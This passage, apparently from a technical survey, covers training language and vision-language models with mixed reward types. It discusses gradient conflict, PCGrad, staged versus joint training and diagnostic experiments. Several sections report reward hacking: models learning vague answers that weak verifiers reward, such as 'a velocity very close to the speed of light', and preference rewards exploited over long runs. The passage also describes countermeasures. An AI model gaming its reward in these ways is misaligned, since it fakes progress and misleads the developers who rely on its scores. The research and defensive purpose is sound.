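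The result is only limited evidence about graded rewards. A box's accuracy reward was its IoU, or 0 if the IoU was below a threshold. The threshold was 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 after that. For the last three quarters of the run, the accuracy reward was therefore either 0 or at least 0.99, which is almost an exact-match reward. Only 27% of the training data used box overlap. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning and perception can be trained in the same run, but it does not test similarity scores for free text.

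The GLM team found more mixed results when it trained a 9B model on four domains, first separately and then together, with the same number of samples per domain in both cases. Joint training did better than training on any single domain for science and mathematics, reading text and charts, and general image questions, but not for locating objects or operating graphical interfaces. This resembles the finding in the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* that separate training seemed to work better for some tasks, including grounding.

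*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) used only checkable rewards and found that training on a uniform sample from several domains beat training on any single domain, for all six target domains.

### When more weight does not help

In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 2B models to transcribe a picture of a Sudoku grid or a graph and then solve the problem, rewarding only correct solutions. This reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but at only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription, because a perfect transcription gets no reward if the reasoning then fails.

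Transcription took up about 2% of the tokens, so it had little weight in the update. When Wu and colleagues raised that weight to one half in one setting, transcription accuracy fell from 22.6% to 2.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 18.8% to 13.2%. The larger weight amplified a signal that carried little information about whether the transcription was right.

Adding a separate reward for correct transcription worked better and raised overall accuracy by up to 6.0 points, but the models gained less in reasoning as they gained more in transcription. Both rewards were binary, so skills can compete even when no reward is graded.

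### The easiest reward to exploit

A weak verifier can dominate a mixed run even if every task has equal weight. If one response in a group of eight fools the verifier and the other seven earn 0, per-group normalisation gives that response an advantage of +2.65. If the same trick works on many prompts, their gradients also point in similar directions. A hundred gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated. Gradients from a hundred different chemistry questions are probably closer to unrelated. Once every response uses the trick, all the rewards in a group are equal and the advantages are zero. Training then stops reinforcing the trick, but nothing trains the model to drop it.

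*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a run in which this seems to have happened. The developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but the verifiers for two other groups of image questions were weak. In one group, the model's reward rose without its answers becoming more accurate. In the other, the model found shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly rewarded by mistake. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and scores on three related benchmarks dropped sharply.

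In pilot experiments, the model learned after more than 500 iterations to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". It answered a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judge models gave both answers high rewards. This problem can occur without graded rewards, because a judge that returns only yes or no could make the same mistake.

The GLM team concludes that one weak verifier can make a whole run collapse. The timing supports this, but the team published no matching run in which only the weak verifiers changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

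One precaution is to limit how long the model trains on the weaker reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model in two stages of reinforcement learning and used preference reward models only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. They found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

They also tried to remove obvious biases from the reward models. For helpfulness, they kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that length alone would not predict the preference. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

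The table shows some results from before and after the second stage, in percent.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Preference of a judge model | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Preference of a judge model | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| C-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 |

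Brief preference training was apparently enough to produce large gains in preference scores without lowering mathematics scores. Part of the gain may reflect judge models' preferences more than better answers, since Guo and colleagues built their preference data by prompting a model in ArenaHard's format. The table has no run that used preference rewards for all 1,700 steps, so it does not show how much limiting their use helped.

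In the same project, the model often mixed languages in its reasoning, so the team added a graded style reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Their ablation showed that this reward slightly lowered performance, which they accepted because the reasoning became easier to read.

StepFun separated the two kinds of reward more strictly. After 600 iterations on verifiable tasks, it trained for 300 iterations on preference prompts that had no checkable answer. A reward model compared each response with one from a stronger model. StepFun also penalised overconfident claims and gave no reward to responses with invented references. The overconfidence penalty favours caution, whereas the earlier verifiable rewards favoured committing to an answer. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* includes ablations of vision encoders, optimisers and architectures, but these do not show whether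 separating the rewards prevented a conflict.

### Keeping habits on their own questions

Distinct prompts and formats give the model a cue about which behaviour to use. For checkable questions, the GLM models must put the final answer between box markers. An answer to an uncheckable question gets a minimal reward if it contains those markers. The GLM team recommends teaching formats by supervised fine-tuning first, because frequent format errors can make a mixture of format and correctness rewards unstable.

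Training a model under one prompt can also change its behaviour under another. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model with one system prompt for long reasoning and another for concise answers. Its developers used only long-reasoning responses in reinforcement learning, yet the concise answers also improved significantly. An unwanted habit could presumably spread between prompts in the same way.

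Developers can also apply each reward to only part of a response. Like the helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model for Seed1.5-VL scores only the final solution. Its scoring of style therefore does not directly reward or penalise the wording of the reasoning, but can still affect it because the same parameters generate both the reasoning and the solution.

Length rules work best when they differ by task. A caption reward like BalCapRL's, which gives nothing to captions far from the reference length, would make no sense for a mathematical derivation. When Ma and colleagues tested their trained model on detection without asking it to think step by step, average length fell from 208 to 93.5 tokens and accuracy rose slightly, from 33.63 to 34.40. The paper also gives 33.63 for the untrained base model, so one of the labels may be wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that long reasoning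 adds little to this task.

A length limit can also cut off a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so that the response earns 0 even if every step was sound. The GLM developers instead end the reasoning at the limit and have the model answer, and the verifier scores that answer. They report that this taught the model to answer after any amount of reasoning.

Another option is to penalise drift from the starting model more strongly where the reward is easier to exploit. Seed1.5-VL's developers mix prompts scored by a reward model and prompts scored by verifiers in every batch. They set the penalty coefficient to 0.00001 for the reward-model prompts, to limit reward hacking, and to 0 for the verifier prompts, to let the model explore freely.

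The nonzero coefficient is very small. Suppose the log-probability of a 1,000-token response has risen by 0.1 per token, or 100 in total. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward, the reward falls by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study of preference training, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. It used a different reward scale, so the values are not directly comparable.

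The GLM team removed the drift penalty after finding that it noticeably held back their vision-language models, and Xiaomi also trained without one. These choices make it plausible that verifiable prompts need a weaker penalty than preference prompts, but the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* justifies its two penalty coefficients by reasoning, without a comparison. Both kinds of prompt train the same parameters, so training on verifiable prompts can also change the model's descriptions. A penalty on the preference prompts limits such changes, whichever reward causes them.

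Stronger verifiers address the exploit directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they are hard to manipulate, and describes using a reward model when the reference answer is free text. StepFun reports that a 120-billion-parameter judge made training significantly more stable than string matching or simple mathematical checks did. StepFun also used this judge to check each training question four times and kept only questions on which all four passes agreed.

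The right way to check an answer depends on the task. In the GLM system, "43" and "43.0" count as the same answer in mathematics but as different answers when the task is to copy text from an image. The developers therefore use a separate verifier for each domain. They recommend testing each verifier on the kinds of answers the model writes, which can reveal answers that are rewarded too highly.

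## Testing whether the reward types cause the trouble

Combining reward types is only one possible reason a mixed run scores lower than expected. The model may have trained too little on each task, or one task may fail even when trained alone. A developer can rule out most other explanations by training each task separately, logging a few metrics per task, and then changing the form of one reward while keeping everything else fixed.

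### Training each task alone

The first step is to compare the mixed run with a separate run on each task that uses the same number of that task's samples. If the mixed run uses 64 closed and 64 free-text questions per batch for 200 steps, the closed-only run should use the same 64 closed questions per batch for 200 steps. Both runs then train on 12,800 closed questions and make the same number of updates.

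Published comparisons often give the single-task models more data. In *ASTOR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on four programming tasks, one with an exact-match reward and three with graded rewards. Every run lasted 400 steps with batches of 128. The joint run divided each batch among the four tasks, so each single-task model trained on about four times as many samples of its task as the joint model did. The table gives one test score per task, in percent, for a 7B and an 8B model.

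| Task (reward) | 7B, untrained | 7B, alone | 7B, joint | 8B, untrained | 8B, alone | 8B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output (0 or 1) | 41.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| Write a program (share of tests passed) | 24.4 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 38.5 | 50.4 | 47.4 |
| Write unit tests (share of code covered) | 24.4 | 30.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Describe a code change (text similarity) | 23.8 | 41.2 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 40.8 | 37.2 |

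The joint model nearly matched the single-task model on the exact-match task but fell short on all three graded tasks. Exact match may have crowded out the graded rewards, or the graded tasks may simply need more samples. The joint models were also two to three points behind on predicting a program's input, which uses the same exact-match reward. It would have been fairer to score the single-task models at step 100, when they had seen as many samples of their own task as the joint model saw in its whole run.

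Training a task alone can also show that mixing tasks is not the cause of a failure. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, trained a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In the 7B version, neither joint training nor training on generation alone significantly improved image generation, so question answering cannot explain the failure. Question answering improved by 0.26 on a six-point scale when trained alone but fell by 0.01 in the joint run, so mixing is a plausible reason it did not improve there.

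Each training setup needs runs with at least two or three random seeds, because a difference between setups that is no larger than the variation between seeds is not evidence of a conflict.

### What to log

If mixing does lower a score, the developer should record the following for each task throughout training:

- the average reward, and a test score that does not use the training reward
- the within-group spread before normalisation, and the share of dead groups
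- the response length, and the share of answers the verifier cannot parse
- the length of the task's gradient
- the cosine between the tasks' gradients

Apart from the separate test score, the first three items take almost no work to collect. Measuring the gradients takes more care because each batch gives only a noisy estimate. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu and colleagues show that noise makes the squared length of a batch gradient too large on average. If the true squared length is 1 and noise adds 15, the gradient looks four times as long as it is. A task with noisier gradients could seem to dominate when it does not.

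Their solution is to split each task's batch in half, compute a gradient from each half, and take the inner product of the two. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average the result equals the gradient's true squared length. To save computation, they use only the model's last attention block. In a check on a 3B model, the same tasks dominated in the first and middle blocks.

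Noise also pulls the measured cosine towards zero. Rao and Rachuri therefore compared gradients from different tasks with gradients from different batches of the same task. In the 7B model, the cosine between tasks averaged −0.0001. Between batches of the same task, it averaged only 0.040 for question answering and 0.006 for image generation, although without noise it would be close to 1. Dividing the cosine between tasks by the geometric mean of the two same-task values roughly corrects for the noise:

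−0.0001 / √(0.040 × 0.006) = −0.006

The gradients were therefore close to perpendicular. But if the measured cosine had been −0.01, the corrected value would have been about −0.65, a severe conflict even though the measured value was close to zero.

Cosines near zero are common in reinforcement learning of language models. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5B model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. The total parameter changes from different tasks had a cosine of about 0.00001. Yet training on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, more than half the gain from training on science. Training on one task can therefore affect another even when their parameter changes are almost perpendicular.

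A negative cosine from a single batch also means little. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of robot control, measured gradients for 112 tasks and found average cosines between −0.0002 and 0.0042. It then checked whether the cosines for the same pairs of tasks kept their sign on fresh samples. A developer can do the same with a mixed run by recomputing the cosine several times, each time on new responses from the same checkpoint.

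Chen and colleagues sum each weight matrix's gradient along all but its last dimension, which leaves about a thousandth of the numbers to compare. The cosine computed from these sums had the same sign as the cosine of the full gradients in 92.3% of 480 comparisons, with an average error of 0.041. This is accurate enough to detect a cosine of −0.4 but not to interpret one of −0.01.

With this method, they found that the gradient for writing unit tests persistently opposed those of other tasks, with cosine similarities below −0.4. The gradients for the exact-match and text-similarity tasks mostly aligned with the others, so the clearest conflict was not between exact match and text similarity. However, half of every task's reward was for following the same answer format, which may have made the gradients more alike.

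### From symptoms to causes

The table lists common patterns in these logs and a test for each suspected cause. "Near zero" and "negative" refer to cosines after correction for noise.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| The task does just as badly when trained alone | Its reward, its data or the model | Mark a sample of responses by hand and compare the marks with the rewards |
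| The mixed run trails a longer single-task run but matches one with equal samples | Too little training on each task | Train on the mixture for longer |
| Most closed groups are dead and the closed gradient shrinks | The closed questions are too easy or too hard | Refill closed groups separately, or change their difficulty |
| Free-text rewards barely differ within groups, but the free-text gradient has a normal length | Per-group normalisation amplifies scoring noise | Score several equally good answers and see whether their rewards differ as much as a typical group's |
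| One gradient is much longer, the cosine is near zero, and the other task improves slowly | Updates of unequal size | Lower the weight of the task with the longer gradient and see whether the slow task catches up |
| The cosine stays negative on fresh samples while one task's score falls | Updates in opposing directions | Remove the opposing part of the gradients and see whether the score recovers |
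| The reward rises while the separate test score stalls or falls | The model exploits a weak verifier or reward model | Rescore saved responses with a stronger judge |
| Closed answers change in length or format as free-text training proceeds | A habit has spread between tasks | Rescore the closed answers with a verifier that ignores format |

Most of these symptoms can occur even if every task uses the same type of reward. The best-documented example is the difference in gradient size.

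### Large gradients under a single reward rule

Wu and colleagues trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 and a 3B version of Llama 3.2. On every task, a response earned 0 for a wrong format, 0.1 for a correct format with a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct answer. Differences between reward types therefore cannot explain the 15-fold and 33-fold gaps in squared gradient length described earlier.

Wu and colleagues looked for other explanations in the training statistics. Within one task, the gradient was larger when the average absolute advantage was larger, and it shrank as the reward rose. Neither relationship held across tasks. For example, at the same absolute advantage, problems from the MATH dataset produced much smaller gradients than financial questions.

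Prompt length did not explain the differences either. The financial questions had the longest prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients. Arithmetic had the shortest, at 105 tokens, but the largest gradients in its mixture. Wu and colleagues found no meaningful connection with response length, and they argue that none should exist because the loss is an average over tokens. But averaging could itself create a connection. If only a few tokens decide whether an answer is correct, each of them gets ten times as much weight in a 50-token response as in a 500-token one. Response length is therefore still worth testing separately in a run with unequal gradients.

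Larger gradients also did not mean more learning. Wu and colleagues measured learning gain at each point as the average reward over the steps after it minus the average over the steps before it. Programming had the largest gradients of the four domains but among the smallest gains.

Optimisation theory suggests why. For a loss f that satisfies two standard conditions,

2μ ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (f − f_min) ≤ 2β

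where f_min is the lowest possible loss, and μ and β depend on how sharply the loss curves. Within one task these constants are fixed, so a longer gradient suggests more room for improvement. Another task has different constants. If two tasks have simple quadratic losses and are equally far above their lowest loss, the one with 33 times the curvature has 33 times the squared gradient length.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a longer gradient could at least guide the choice of training data. They sampled tasks with longer gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance. The table shows the average test accuracy, in percent, for this method and for equal sampling.

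| Model | Four domains, equal | Four domains, by gradient | Mathematics, equal | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small amounts. Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning gains. They did not test whether making the gradients equal in size would help the neglected tasks.

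Rao and Rachuri did test this, with little success. Their image-generation gradients were about 14 times as large as their question-answering gradients, mainly because an image takes 576 tokens and a text answer only 30 to 100. They call this imbalance the dominant cause of interference. But three ways of correcting it produced gains of only 0.01 to 0.04 in question answering, compared with 0.26 when they trained that task alone. A large imbalance therefore need not be the main problem.

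### Changing only the form of the reward

To test whether the type of reward matters, a developer can convert the free-text scores to 0 or 1 and leave everything else unchanged. A cheap version needs no further training:

1. Sample responses to a few hundred free-text prompts from a saved checkpoint.
2. Score each response with the graded reward, then convert the same scores to 0 or 1 with a threshold.
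3. Compute one gradient from the graded scores and another from the converted ones.
4. Compare their lengths, and their cosines with the gradient for closed questions.

The model, prompts and responses are identical, so any difference comes from the form of the reward. But the result applies to only one moment in training and does not show whether the difference affects the final scores.

The full control therefore compares two mixed runs, one with the graded reward and one with the thresholded version, using the same prompts, order, number of responses and training steps. Comparing joint with staged training, as in MedCCO, does not isolate the reward, because staging also changes the order and difficulty of the questions. Replacing a verifier with a reward model on the same prompts is a related test, but it changes both the form of the score and what counts as a good answer.

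The threshold should be close to the median score of the model's current answers, to keep dead groups rare.

Even a well-chosen threshold discards information, which could by itself worsen performance on the free-text task. To measure that effect, the developer also trains only on free text with each version of the reward. The table shows two possible outcomes, with made-up scores that all represent results on the same independent test.

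| Free-text reward | Trained alone | In the mixed run | Lost by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Thresholded, first outcome | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| Thresholded, second outcome | 57 | 51 | 6 |

In both outcomes, thresholding lowers the score by three points when the model trains on free text alone, because it discards information. In the first outcome, mixing lowers the score by two points with the thresholded reward and six with the graded one, so the graded form accounts for about four of the six points. In the second, mixing lowers the score by six points with either reward, so the graded form is not the cause.

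This estimate combines four scores, so it is noisier than any one of them. If each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the estimate has a standard deviation of two. Running four seeds in each of the four settings would reduce that to one point, enough to detect a four-point effect.

If the closed task recovers after thresholding, the form of the free-text reward could be only part of the reason. Thresholding also gives every response in some free-text groups the same reward, so those groups stop contributing and free text has less influence on the shared parameters. That alone might let the closed task recover. A third mixed run can separate these effects by keeping the graded reward but skipping every free-text group whose responses all fall on the same side of the threshold. If the closed task recovers in this run too, the likely reason is that fewer free-text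 groups contributed. If it recovers only with thresholded rewards, the form of the reward probably matters.

### Removing the opposing part of a gradient

If the cosine is reliably negative, the developer can try PCGrad, the gradient projection method of Yu and colleagues. When two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

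and likewise for g₂. If the inner product is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients unchanged.

Take the earlier example in which the closed-task gradient is (10, 0) and the free-text gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −6. PCGrad changes the closed-task gradient to

(10, 0) + 6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, 4.8)

and the free-text gradient to

(−0.6, 0.8) + 0.06 × (10, 0) = (0, 0.8)

The average of the two is (3.2, 2.8). Per unit of step size, the closed task improves by 32, instead of 47 with the plain average, and the free-text task improves by 0.32 instead of getting worse by 2.5.

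The combined improvement falls from 44.5 to 32.3, so for small steps PCGrad protects the weaker task but reduces the total improvement. Yu and colleagues prove that with two tasks it can produce a better total after one step if the gradients are sufficiently opposed and unequal in length, the curvature is high and the step is large. These guarantees apply to plain gradient steps. Adam rescales each parameter separately after the projection, which can bring back some of the opposition.

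PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task, whereas ordinary training adds the gradients together as it computes them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each additional gradient takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Rao and Rachuri trained only a small set of added parameters, which needs much less memory. PCGrad gave them no significant improvement on either task, as expected, because at a cosine of −0.003 it removes a component only 0.3% as long as the gradient.

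PCGrad's general value is also disputed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat more complex multi-task methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for language and vision tasks when the weights in the sum were well tuned. However, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that for linear models with limited capacity, a weighted sum cannot in general reach every optimal trade-off. A developer should at least try a few task weights before adding the extra computation that projection requires.

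Several teams have used projection or related methods in reinforcement learning of language models, though not to reconcile closed and free-text questions. *GTA* (2025) combines supervised and reinforcement learning for text classification, and keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient when the two gradients conflict. *CORD* (2026) trains agents with GRPO and distillation (imitating another model) together. In its main comparisons, it leaves the GRPO gradient unchanged and removes the part of the distillation gradient that opposes the GRPO gradient.

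Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, use projection within GRPO to reduce conflict between the reward gradient and the gradient of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They argue that full projection can remove useful signal when gradients are noisy, so their method removes only a fraction of the opposing part of the reward gradient. That fraction is 75% if the penalty gradient has a third of the reward gradient's variance. They apply the method only to the feed-forward layers, which saved training time and worked about as well as applying it everywhere. For three models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

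Robotics provides a clearer test of when projection helps. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) combines PPO with a version of PCGrad that prioritizes rewards for completing the task over rewards for smooth or efficient movement. Performance improved by an average of 4.6% across 13 tasks, and tended to improve more where the gradients conflicted more (rank correlation 0.74).

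## Training together, in stages or as separate models

To build one model that answers both closed and free-text questions, a team can train on both kinds together, train on one and then the other, or train a specialist on each and combine them. Each approach has shown strengths in at least one experiment. The results seem to depend mostly on whether training on only one kind of question helps or harms performance on the other, which a team can measure before choosing an approach.

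### One set of prompts, two ways to reward the maths

Yin and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. Their main runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, on 5,000 prompts for 60 steps of PPO. In the mixed runs below, half the prompts were competition mathematics and half were chat requests, such as a question about affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A reward model always scored the chat half. A verifier scored the maths half in one run, and the same reward model scored it in another.

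All scores are percentages. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

| Training | Prompts | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths only, verifier | 5,000 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only, reward model | 5,000 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
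| Mixed, verifier on maths | 5,000 | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mixed, reward model on both | 5,000 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| The same with another seed | 5,000 | 80.6 | 52.5 | 77.0 |
| Maths, then chat | 10,000 | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 10,000 | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Mixed training showed no sign of hurting maths performance. The mixed run with a verifier scored 81.0 on MATH500, compared with 79.8 after training on maths alone, even though it had half as many maths prompts. The difference is six problems out of 500 and could be chance.

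The verifier's advantage over the reward model in the mixed runs is also doubtful. The verifier run scored 81.0 against 78.6 for the reward-model run, but the second seed of the reward-model run reached 80.6. On AlpacaEval, the reward model led by 6.0 to 7.5 points, which is more than the difference between seeds. On Arena-Hard, all three mixed runs were within a point of one another.

### Interference or a missing reward

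The lower AlpacaEval score could mean that the verifier's updates interfered with what the model was learning about chat, or that responses in half of each batch were no longer rewarded for the qualities AlpacaEval measures.

Another run by Yin and colleagues helps to separate the two. They trained a model only on chat, using about 3,000 prompts, for 30 steps of 1,024 responses, or 30,720 responses. The mixed run lasted 60 steps and about half of each batch was chat, so it learned from about as many chat responses. The chat-only model scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval and the mixed model scored 46.5.

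By this measure, the maths half of the training neither improved nor harmed the model's chat performance. When the reward model scored the maths responses too, the model also learned something from them about the qualities that AlpacaEval measures. When all the prompts were mathematics, the same change raised the score from 29.9 to 34.3. A missing reward therefore explains the gap better than interference does, although some interference could still have cancelled a benefit from the maths.

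The gap is hard to interpret precisely for two reasons. Yin and colleagues divided the reward-model scores by 20 only in the run with a verifier, which changed the weight of the chat half as well as the reward for maths. AlpacaEval scores also rose very unevenly. The run on 5,000 chat prompts scored 45.1 after ten passes through the data and 61.2 after fifteen, so a run that is only slightly behind in training can look much worse.

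A mixed run that included general questions, mostly from science and engineering, scored 46.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, after five passes, while other runs scored about 80. By the tenth pass it had reached 80.5, so a team that stopped early might have reported a severe conflict.

### Both orders of staging

Each stage of the staged runs trained on its own 5,000 prompts for 60 steps. Yin and colleagues did not train a joint model on 10,000 prompts, so the extra training alone might explain why the staged runs reached the highest MATH500 and Arena-Hard scores.

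The paper concludes that the order decides which gain the model keeps, but the differences are small. Training on maths first scored 2.8 points higher on MATH500 than training on chat first, while two seeds of a single setting differed by 2.0 points. Training on chat first scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, and the two orders tied on Arena-Hard.

The clearest sign of forgetting is the fall in AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 when maths training followed chat training. But 61.2 may have been an unusually high starting point. Two runs with smaller reward models from the same family scored about 54 on AlpacaEval and slightly more on Arena-Hard. When the second stage used general questions instead of competition maths, the AlpacaEval score fell only to 60.4.

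### A chat stage that erased mathematics

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger forgetting. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online direct preference optimisation. At each step, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes a better response more likely relative to a worse one. On maths, the pair is one response that a verifier marks correct and one that it marks incorrect. On chat, the pair is the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Because the scores are used only to choose the pair, their scale cannot affect the balance between tasks.

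| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

The jointly trained model came within 1.4 points of the maths specialist, about one standard error, and outscored the chat specialist on both chat tests. The chat gain may come from the extra data, since the joint model had 50,000 chat prompts and the specialist had only 1,000. The joint run used twice as many maths prompts as chat prompts because the model's answers to roughly half the maths problems were all right or all wrong, which left no usable pair.

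When chat training followed maths training, the MATH500 score fell from 58.7 to 33.3, well below that of the untrained model. Yin and colleagues saw the score rise during the same kind of stage. Both results are consistent with the effect of chat training alone, which lowered MATH500 by 12.4 points in the first experiment and raised it by 7.6 in the second.

It is less clear why chat training had opposite effects. Differences in the reward models or the algorithms could be responsible. The starting model does not fully explain the result, since Yin and colleagues also trained a 3B Llama model that already followed instructions, and chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 47.2. Repeating the same 1,000 prompts does not fully explain it either, because the chat stage that followed maths used 100,000 samples.

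### Multiple-choice questions as an anchor

Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, argue that clear rewards can stabilise training on noisy ones. They mixed medical multiple-choice questions, scored by exact match, with open questions, scored by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the answer and reference share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. They trained with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that replaces groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

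The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four multiple-choice tests.

| Training | Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 18,600 | 57.2 | 69.8 | 71.6 |
| Open only | 16,000 | 40.2 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Both | 34,600 | 59.8 | 72.4 | 71.8 |

The mixture scored highest for all three models, but it also had nearly twice as many questions. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept the total at 18,600 and rewrote the English multiple-choice questions as open ones. The 7B model's average fell from 69.8 to 66.5, and rewriting the Chinese questions as well lowered it to 63.1. Adding open questions therefore helped, but replacing multiple-choice questions with them did not. The tests are themselves multiple-choice, which favours training on that format.

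The evidence for a stabilising effect comes from 1,000 separate open questions. The 7B model answered 50.1% correctly after training on open questions alone and 54.4% after training on the mixture, but it also answered 54.0% correctly after training on multiple-choice questions alone. The clear rewards may have made training with the noisy ones more stable, or the model may have carried over medical knowledge from the multiple-choice questions.

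Qiu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the same mixture with the Jaccard scores converted to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.6. This version averaged 71.3 on the multiple-choice tests, compared with 72.4 for the graded version, and almost all of the difference came from one test of 717 biology questions. The graded reward did no visible harm to performance on closed questions in this comparison, but one run per version is too few to rule out a loss of about a point.

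For all three models, the mixture did worse than multiple-choice training alone on a set of 100 medical dialogues. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the short, factual answers in their training data and to the Jaccard reward for free-text answers, which favours brevity.

### Why a later stage can erase an earlier one

When a model trains on maths and chat together, forgetting partly corrects itself, because maths questions regain influence on the updates as the model starts to get them wrong. In a stage with only chat prompts, the model's maths can deteriorate without changing any reward, so training doesn't correct the decline.

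*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a series of NVIDIA reasoning models, argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. It gives two reasons: the model trains on its own responses, so it keeps sampling old behaviour that still earns a reward, and most rewards favour accurate, concise answers. This argument is incomplete, because chat prompts seldom elicit mathematical derivations and so give the model little practice at them. The paper does predict forgetting when two rewards conflict sharply and their prompts are similar.

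In an example from its own results, the developers trained an 8B model with GRPO first on preferences, then on checkable instructions such as word limits, and finally on maths and programming. IFEval tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| After this stage | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
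|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Preferences | 45.5 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Checkable instructions | 83.3 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Maths | 84.7 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Programming | 83.1 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 |

The preference stage lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Both rewards apply to ordinary requests, but the reward model gives higher scores to appealing responses, while the verifier rewards only compliant ones. The later stages changed scores on earlier skills by less than four points each. Preference training improved maths and programming, although its prompts contained neither.

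The developers limited the damage in two ways. They removed maths prompts from the preference stage, because leaving them in had lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2% in early experiments. In the instruction stage, they gated the reward model's score so that only responses that followed the instructions received it. Using a verifier alone had reduced preference scores, because a badly written summary can still get full marks for meeting a length limit.

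### Replay and penalties for drift

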